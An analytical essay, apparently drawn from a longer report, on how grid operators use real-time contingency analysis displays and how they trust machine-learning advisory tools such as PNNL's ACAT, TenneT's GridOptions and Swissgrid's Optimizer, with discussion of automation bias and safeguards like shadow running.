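An operator who has seen the same violation for months needs to know what is different today. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness by Phasor Measurement Unit (PMU) Data Visualization* (Rantanen, Fokoué and colleagues, 2018) describes displays designed for the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the transmission grid in the Pacific Northwest. One plots how fast readings are changing, so that buses with unusual changes stand out. It also compresses older data along the time axis to leave more room for recent events. The designers had no chance to test their prototypes with operators, and only 11 dispatchers answered their survey.

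A similar display for RTCA would draw attention to a small rise in a familiar violation. It would also have to list changes in the equipment behind the prediction, because a false violation can become real without its percentage changing. The display should let operators compare the current run with the last one they saw, as well as with the previous run, because a violation that appeared three hours ago is new to someone who has just come on shift.

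Sound can alert an operator to a display that isn't in view. In both student experiments, the computer beeped until the participant acknowledged the problem, so the results show how well people use a map after an alarm, not whether they would notice a violation without one.

The Imperial Irrigation District (IID) needed that kind of prompt in 2011. After the blackout, it began requiring its operators to keep the RTCA display open and added, or began adding, an audible alarm. If these changes had been in place on the day of the blackout, the operator would probably have known about the predicted overload in time to call the reliability coordinator or start the gas turbines.

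But IID's practice would still have been to wait for the first transformer to fail before acting, so operators who heard the alarm on other days that summer might have learned to silence it. Neither change would have helped much after the Arizona line tripped, because both transformers probably disconnected before RTCA could finish another run.

A better alert would have shown how much time the operator had. If the display had shown that protection would disconnect the second transformer before any turbine could start, the operator would have had a reason to question the plan.

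Operators also need to know whether the result is current and sound. Anderson and colleagues list the classes into which RTCA sorts contingencies, including "unsolved", "partially solved", "not harmful" and "not active". A count for each class would show operators when the contingency list is half empty, as in the case NERC described. The display should show the ages of the state estimate, the contingency run and the neighbours' data separately, since any of them can be old while the others are recent.

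PNNL's second experiment in 2009 came close to testing whether it helps to show operators the quality of their data. The same seven people took part, and one group had a phasor state estimator, a tool that helps operators find bad measurements. Median ratings were higher with the tool in all four areas. One expert's ratings favoured the tool for recognising the situation and finding cues, at the 10 per cent significance level, while the other's showed no significant difference. The experiment was again small, and the participants had had more practice by then. The result is still mildly encouraging for displays that help operators decide which data to doubt.

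A display can also attach a remedy to each violation, as *Alleviating Contingency Violations through Visual Analytics and Suggested Actions* proposes for GCA. Software can test a proposed action against every contingency, which might have warned the GCA user that raising Doyle's output would overload another line. The wording of the advice matters too. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance for Power Grid* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) evaluated an experimental recommender that identified equipment by bus numbers, although operators know substations by name. But a ready-made remedy also lets the operator skip the story and miss a chance to notice that the prediction is wrong.

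### When a clear display shows a wrong answer

Designers hope that clearer displays will restore operators' trust in RTCA, but an attractive display could make a wrong model more persuasive. Which of these happens probably depends on the kind of error.

Maps can expose wrong connections. In the three-bus example, a map would show the open line as live, and an operator who knew it was open would see the mistake immediately, whereas an empty table of violations would give the operator nothing to question. Maps are much less help with a wrong impedance, like the one in the 2011 model of the Coachella Valley transformers, because the map would look just as plausible with the wrong value.

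In the 2023 study, the engineers were less confident with the contour maps that distorted the data, which is somewhat reassuring. But the distortion came from how the maps were drawn, and the engineers could compare them with another drawing of the same data. An operator can't compare RTCA's model with the grid so easily. The nearest equivalent of an airport screener's X-ray image would be a display of the meter readings beside the estimated flows, along with the breakers that RTCA opened to simulate the failure and the schemes it assumed would operate. An operator could then look for the particular errors that have made past predictions wrong.

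Neither the student experiments nor the GCA experiment included false predictions, so they can't show whether participants judged predictions better or were just more willing to believe them. A fair test would plant errors in the model and record how often operators acted on correct and false predictions. Suppose operators acted on 60 per cent of correct predictions and 30 per cent of false ones with the old display, and on 85 and 60 per cent with a new one. Their d′, which measures how well they tell correct predictions from false ones, would be about 0.78 with either display. If half the predictions were correct, their share of right decisions would fall from 65 to 62.5 per cent.

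Managers at that utility would see operators responding to many more warnings and might conclude that the new display had restored trust. The extra responses could still be worthwhile where a missed overload would cost far more than an unnecessary change in generation. But the company could have gotten them without buying a new display, by telling operators to act on more warnings.

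## Does the record predict the fate of machine-learning advice?

Real-time contingency analysis (RTCA) lists what might overload. Developers now want software that also proposes what to do about it. Many of them use machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from a large number of examples instead of following equations that engineers wrote. An argument from precedent predicts a cool reception:

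1. Operators discounted earlier tools because the results were often wrong or unavailable.
2. Machine-learning advice will also be wrong, in ways that operators notice.
3. Operators will not easily tell the good advice from the bad.
4. So they will discount it, or use it selectively.

The last line is a weaker claim than it seems, because operators use RTCA selectively too, as CAISO's procedure directs. The argument is interesting only if it implies that operators will reject advice that would have helped them.

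### What operators did with the older tools

The best evidence for the claim about earlier tools is still the western interviews, in which operators named the missing schemes and wrong connections that led them to ignore RTCA. Operators will presumably also ignore a learned model if they can name its faults.

But the three blackout inquiries describe software that had stopped, that nobody had opened or that nobody had run. They suggest that machine-learning advice could also go unused because nobody connected it to live data or put it where operators would see it.

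Operators hesitated over the state estimator in the early 1980s, but now a single failed run can bring out a support team. If RTCA and the estimator are a guide, operators will use a new tool patchily for years and then come to depend on it. I would not rely too heavily on this precedent, because nobody can work through 9,000 contingencies by hand, whereas an operator who sees a violation often already has a remedy in mind. A program that recommends remedies has to compete with the operator's own.

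### One engineer and seven scenarios

The most direct evidence concerns the AI-Based Contingency Action Tool (ACAT), a prototype from PNNL. Its developers simulated many levels of load and generation on one model grid and trained a neural network on the resulting violations. Given a new violation, ACAT computes a series of steps towards a known stable state, and the network checks those steps for further violations. The operator reads the steps as text on a large monitor.

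Wenskovitch and colleagues tried ACAT in 2022 with one pilot participant. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes this person as a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked at several utilities and had experience of real-time control rooms. The participant solved seven scenarios on the IEEE 118-bus system, a standard test grid, each with and without ACAT. The table omits one scenario, which the participant solved from memory. The action penalty measures how much the participant changed the grid to clear the violations, so lower is better.

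| What the grid had lost | Seconds without ACAT | Seconds with ACAT | Penalty without ACAT | Penalty with ACAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, causing high voltages | 462 | 103 | 77 | 296 |
| Line, causing overloads | 417 | 630 | 568 | 491 |
| Transformer, causing an overload | 468 | 918 | 369 | 182 |
| Line, risking voltage collapse | 605 | 721 | 448 | 592 |
| Transformer, causing voltage collapse | 289 | 148 | 203 | 370 |
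| Line, risking a blackout | 560 | 746 | 565 | 876 |

In the six comparisons, the participant was never both faster and easier on the grid with ACAT. But the ACAT trial came first in at least four of them, so the participant had more practice by the unaided attempt. Practice could also have made ACAT look better in the transformer overload, where it seemed to halve the penalty. The participant had already solved that scenario once without ACAT, and a repeat without it scored 285.

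In five of the seven scenarios, the participant's average trust in ACAT was between 1.7 and 2.3 out of five, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the written procedures. The participant learned this distrust quickly. In the first scenario, they rated ACAT about as reliable and competent as the procedures, but those ratings had dropped by the second.

The reasons were specific, as in the western interviews. ACAT recommended cutting off customers far too often, while the participant solved every scenario without cutting any off. ACAT never suggested switching a line or starting an idle power plant. The participant also took longer to interpret the advice than to fix the problem unaided, and therefore often disregarded it.

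This supports the premise that operators will notice errors, but only for an early prototype. A developer could replace bus numbers with substation names in an afternoon, and could make the program treat load shedding as a last resort. It is harder to explain why trust stayed low even in the two scenarios where the penalty fell substantially. Perhaps two successes were too few to restore trust after a bad start, or perhaps the participant couldn't tell that they were successes, because operators don't see the penalty score of the solution they didn't choose.

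PNNL later ran experiments on the same test grid with operations engineering staff. In *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust*, Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues (2023) report that participants reduced the severity of violations in 85 per cent of scenarios. In 57 per cent, a person with the recommender did at least as well as the person alone on a penalty for adjustments such as changes in generation. In 83 per cent, the person with the recommender beat the recommender alone.

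The 57 per cent includes ties, so scores were worse with the recommender in 43 per cent of scenarios, which is a poor result for a new tool. The 83 per cent is more encouraging because it suggests that people filtered the advice and kept the better parts, although a program that sheds load too readily is easy to beat. The figures fit selective use better than outright rejection, but they could rest on very few cases, since four scenarios out of seven would give 57 per cent and five out of six would give 83.

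### An answer from outside the training data

ACAT learned from a grid with one fixed topology, meaning one arrangement of connections. Real grids change theirs every day.

Suppose three identical lines run from Seattle to Renton, and every training example has all three in service. If one trips, each of the others picks up half its flow (ignoring side routes), so the program learns that a trip multiplies the loading by 1.5. Then a crew takes one line out for repairs, and the other two run at 60 per cent of their limits. Under the learned rule, losing another would load the last line to 90 per cent, within its limit, but the actual loading would be 120 per cent. A neural network has thousands of inputs and a more complicated rule, but it can't learn the effect of an outage that none of its examples contain.

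A power flow calculation would get 120 if it had the right list of lines in service. With the wrong list it would make the same mistake as the learned rule, so a physics calculation does not protect against a topology error in the model. Unlike the power flow calculation, the learned program can also go wrong when the list is right.

A power flow may also fail to solve, which at least warns operators that something is wrong, whereas a learned model will usually return an answer anyway. In ACAT's hardest scenario, the contingency analysis did not converge, but ACAT still gave advice. With it, the participant cleared every violation, but took three minutes longer and changed the grid more than in the unaided attempt, which left almost no violations. Advice that is available when the usual way of checking it fails could be especially valuable or dangerous, and one trial can't settle which.

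Engineers can train a program on many topologies, and a computer could easily simulate every combination of up to three outages among 20 elements. But a grid of 1,000 lines has about 166 million combinations of exactly three outages, so the program would have to generalise from a sample, and nobody could say beforehand where it would generalise badly. Engineers must also keep tuning such models because the grid sometimes changes very fast, as ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) warns.

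These errors would be hard to notice, which is a problem for the operator and also weakens the argument from precedent. Operators stopped trusting RTCA when they caught its mistakes, but a program that makes plausible errors on unusual days, when everyone is busy, might keep their trust for years.

### Checking an action is easier than finding one

Operators may be unable to judge advice from a program whose reasoning they can't follow. ERCOT says this difficulty makes power system experts hesitate to trust machine-learning recommendations and has helped to slow adoption. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who said most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why.

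Operators are used to checking the data on their displays. Anderson and colleagues describe them applying simple rules, such as whether the power flowing into a substation equals the power flowing out. Operators have no similar rule for checking a neural network's internal computations.

But an operator can check whether a proposed action works without knowing how a program found it. Twenty switches have more than a million combined settings, so finding a good one is hard, but testing one takes a single run of contingency analysis in a study program. In this respect, advice about remedies is easier to judge than RTCA's own warnings, which operators can rarely test.

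The objection is a good one for recommended actions, but it is weak for programs that choose which contingencies to analyse, because the operator has nothing to check if the program leaves out a dangerous one. The test also takes time, and it would not catch a wrong line rating because it uses the same network model as everything else.

Wenskovitch and colleagues doubt that better explanations alone would have persuaded their participant. ACAT's advice was often poor, and explaining clearly why it recommended cutting off customers would not have made that good advice.

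### Too little trust or too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated aid suggests instead of looking for other evidence. It leads people to miss problems the aid doesn't report and to follow wrong advice. The cry-wolf effect is the opposite tendency, in which false alarms make people less likely to heed an aid. There is evidence for both.

FirstEnergy's operators kept trusting their alarms in 2003 after the alarms had gone silent, and the students in Wiczorek and Meyer's study followed a poor aid too often. But the ACAT participant discounted the program after one or two bad experiences. The most obvious difference is that an expert could see ACAT's errors on the screen, while FirstEnergy's operators had no sign that their alarms had failed.

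Better advice should therefore shift the main danger from operators rejecting good recommendations to operators accepting bad ones. Suppose that operators accept half of a program's recommendations unchecked when 70 per cent are good, and that this share rises by about eight percentage points for every ten-point gain in accuracy, the rate Schuler and Yang found for alarms. Operators would then accept 70 per cent unchecked when 95 per cent are good.

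| Per 1,000 recommendations | 70% good | 95% good |
|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations | 300 | 50 |
| Share that operators accept unchecked | 50% | 70% |
| Bad recommendations accepted unchecked | 150 | 35 |

The better program leads to far fewer mistakes, although each bad recommendation is more likely to get past the operator. That is a good trade if the remaining errors are ordinary ones, but it may not be if they cluster in storms and unusual topologies, where one mistake could black out a city. Wenskovitch and colleagues cite research by Onnasch and others, which found that automation failures do the most harm when the level of automation is highest.

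Language models add a further worry because they can put a recommendation into confident, well-organised prose, and readers may take fluency as a sign of competence. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) presents eGridGPT, an assistant from a US national laboratory that combines a language model with grid simulations. One of its intended uses is to help operators deal with 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Nobody could check a summary of those alarms line by line, so an operator would have to take most of it on trust. The simulations should help with advice about actions, but they can't show that a summary has left out an important alarm.

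I know of no experiment that gave grid operators fluent but wrong advice and counted how often they followed it. Until someone runs one, the evidence that operators would trust machine-learning advice too much comes from other kinds of automation, and the evidence that they would trust it too little comes largely from one engineer and a rough prototype.

Operators can also be wrong to reject a program's advice. In one ACAT scenario, the participant found a complete solution in the study program but skipped a step when carrying it out, confident that a single action would be enough, and violations remained. E.ON Netz's staff made a similar mistake at Landesbergen in 2006.

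### In control rooms since 2024

In August 2024, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory still said that machine learning could one day become a trusted partner for operators. A few machine-learning tools have reached control rooms since then, but most of them don't advise on contingencies.

The closest example is GridOptions, which the Dutch operator TenneT uses to plan for overloads up to a day ahead. It proposes low-cost ways to reroute power by switching at substations. According to *GridOptions tool*, the choice is hard because there are so many possible arrangements and operators must be able to move from one to the next as conditions change through the day. The program shows several strategies with the predicted flows for each, and the operator decides.

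*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) studied all eight users of the tool, who were senior operators. They scored it 69 out of 100 for trust and acceptance. Three of them also rated its usability at 92 and reported almost no workload, but the researchers had picked two of those three because they handled the tool especially well.

Only eight people used the tool, but the result covers all of them, and they worked with it in a real control room. It counts against any general claim that operators reject such advice. It is weaker evidence about machine learning, because GridOptions uses an optimisation method that searches for a varied set of good options. The trust questions were also partly about AI tools in general. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the test included no poor advice, so it can't show whether the users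 would have caught any.

Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, had a rougher start. Its Optimizer recommends when to buy control energy, the power that corrects short-term imbalances between generation and demand. According to Swissgrid (2026), the staff asked why a machine should do better at something they had done for decades. They hardly used the Optimizer, partly because it took too much time. The company brought in interns to help in the control room, and usage rose. Between January and May 2025, Swissgrid turned the Optimizer into an autopilot that activates control energy by itself, while operators regularly check the results.

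The interns increased use without necessarily changing any operator's opinion, and automation then removed the need for operators to accept each recommendation. Swissgrid describes this as earning trust, which may be right. But a company whose operators won't take a program's advice can also stop requiring their acceptance, and the argument from precedent leaves out this possibility.

Judging the program's decisions was easier for control energy than it would be for contingencies. An imbalance shows up within minutes, so the company can see whether the program bought too much or too little. It is much harder to tell whether moving 200 megawatts off a line that never tripped was right.

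American grid operators have mostly begun with work where errors are cheaper:

- CAISO has tested a language-model tool called Genie on its records of planned outages. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that its vendor, OATI, first spent months listening to more than 200 CAISO staff, and that the tool does not make predictions. In OATI's announcement, a CAISO executive hoped it would free up operators' time.
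- ERCOT uses learned models to forecast how much energy batteries hold and how much large flexible customers will draw. In 2025 it listed real-time advice from language models only as a potential use.
- PJM, which coordinates the grid in much of the eastern United States, uses a Google tool to review applications from new power plants. Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, lists uses in operations as possibilities and calls operators' discretion "more important than ever".

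More AI tools for operators are being developed. The US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is funding tools to support operators in real time, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026). A European project, described in CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, is studying three ways of dividing the work between people and software. For now, though, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* places the first tools in an "assistance" role, supplying context and recommendations. NESO's review of switching software found that a handful of transmission operators were in the early stages of using machine learning, and that user interfaces were underdeveloped for control rooms.

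NERC has encouraged the use of AI. After a presidential order on AI in October 2023, *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, submitted to the Energy Department, concentrated on how AI could support reliability. NERC's rules on real-time assessments don't prescribe a method, so a company could use a machine-learning model in its half-hourly assessment. It would presumably then need a procedure to address the quality of the model's analysis. That requirement might not cover a program that only suggested remedies after the assessment.

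State officials have started to look at overreliance, the opposite risk from disuse. New York audited its utilities' use of AI and warned of "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

### Safeguards and the old record

Checking advice by power flow is the most valuable safeguard, because it would have caught the 90 per cent error on the Seattle–Renton lines before an operator saw it. The program should test each action against the full contingency list. Speed used to be an obstacle, since testing ten options takes 20 minutes if a full run takes two. IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) reports at least a tenfold improvement in the performance of TenneT's standard security processes, which would cut the 20 minutes to two. The check can't find errors in the network model. If the power flow doesn't solve,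 the display should mark the advice as unchecked.

In shadow running, the company runs the program on live data for a while without showing operators its advice, and engineers study what it would have recommended. This spares operators the kind of early blunders that ruined ACAT's reputation, but testing the program in rare conditions takes much longer. If a program makes no bad recommendation in n independent cases, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 cases. Ordinary operation, at 20 cases a day, provides that many in 15 days, but if the grid has several lines out unexpectedly only five times a year, collecting 300 such cases takes 60 years. Engineers would have to make up the shortfall with simulated cases and data from past disturbances.

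A shadow program could also stop without anyone noticing, as MISO's estimator did in 2003, so it needs someone whose job is to watch it.

Publishing error rates would hold the new software to a higher standard than RTCA, but it would be worthwhile. The company should publish separate rates for ordinary and severe conditions, because a single average could mislead operators. Suppose a program gives 950 recommendations in ordinary conditions, of which 98 per cent are good, and 50 in severe ones, of which half are good. Its overall score is 95.6 per cent, and an operator who relied on that figure in a storm would greatly overestimate the program's reliability.

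A program could attach a probability to each recommendation, and engineers can test whether these probabilities are accurate. If 200 recommendations are each given a 90 per cent probability, about 180 should pass the power flow check. If only 150 do, the probabilities are too high. But a program may give equally high probabilities during an outage that was missing from its training examples, so the probabilities are least reliable when operators most need them. I would rather show operators how the present grid differs from the training examples, with a message such as "no examples with this line out".

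The program could also abstain, giving no answer when conditions are too unfamiliar. A learned model would then stop visibly, as a power flow does when it fails to solve, which should reduce operators' trust less than a hidden error would. The simplest version compares the lines in service with those in the training set. However, the program will give no answer on bad days, so operators must stay in practice without it. A company that counts how often its operators use the program, as Swissgrid did, may also be tempted to make it abstain less.

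Many of RTCA's false violations lasted because the people who saw them couldn't correct the model, and correcting it was nobody's priority. A learned model needs a named owner who is told about every new line and scheme, decides when to retrain, and can withdraw the program when it is out of date. The owner also needs a record of the program's inputs and recommendations, which most utilities apparently lack. Finding such people will be hard. ERCOT admits that few of its staff are prepared to develop machine-learning software, because it has always hired for power-system experience. Stopping that would be a mistake, because the ACAT participant needed that experience to see that nobody's power had to be cut.
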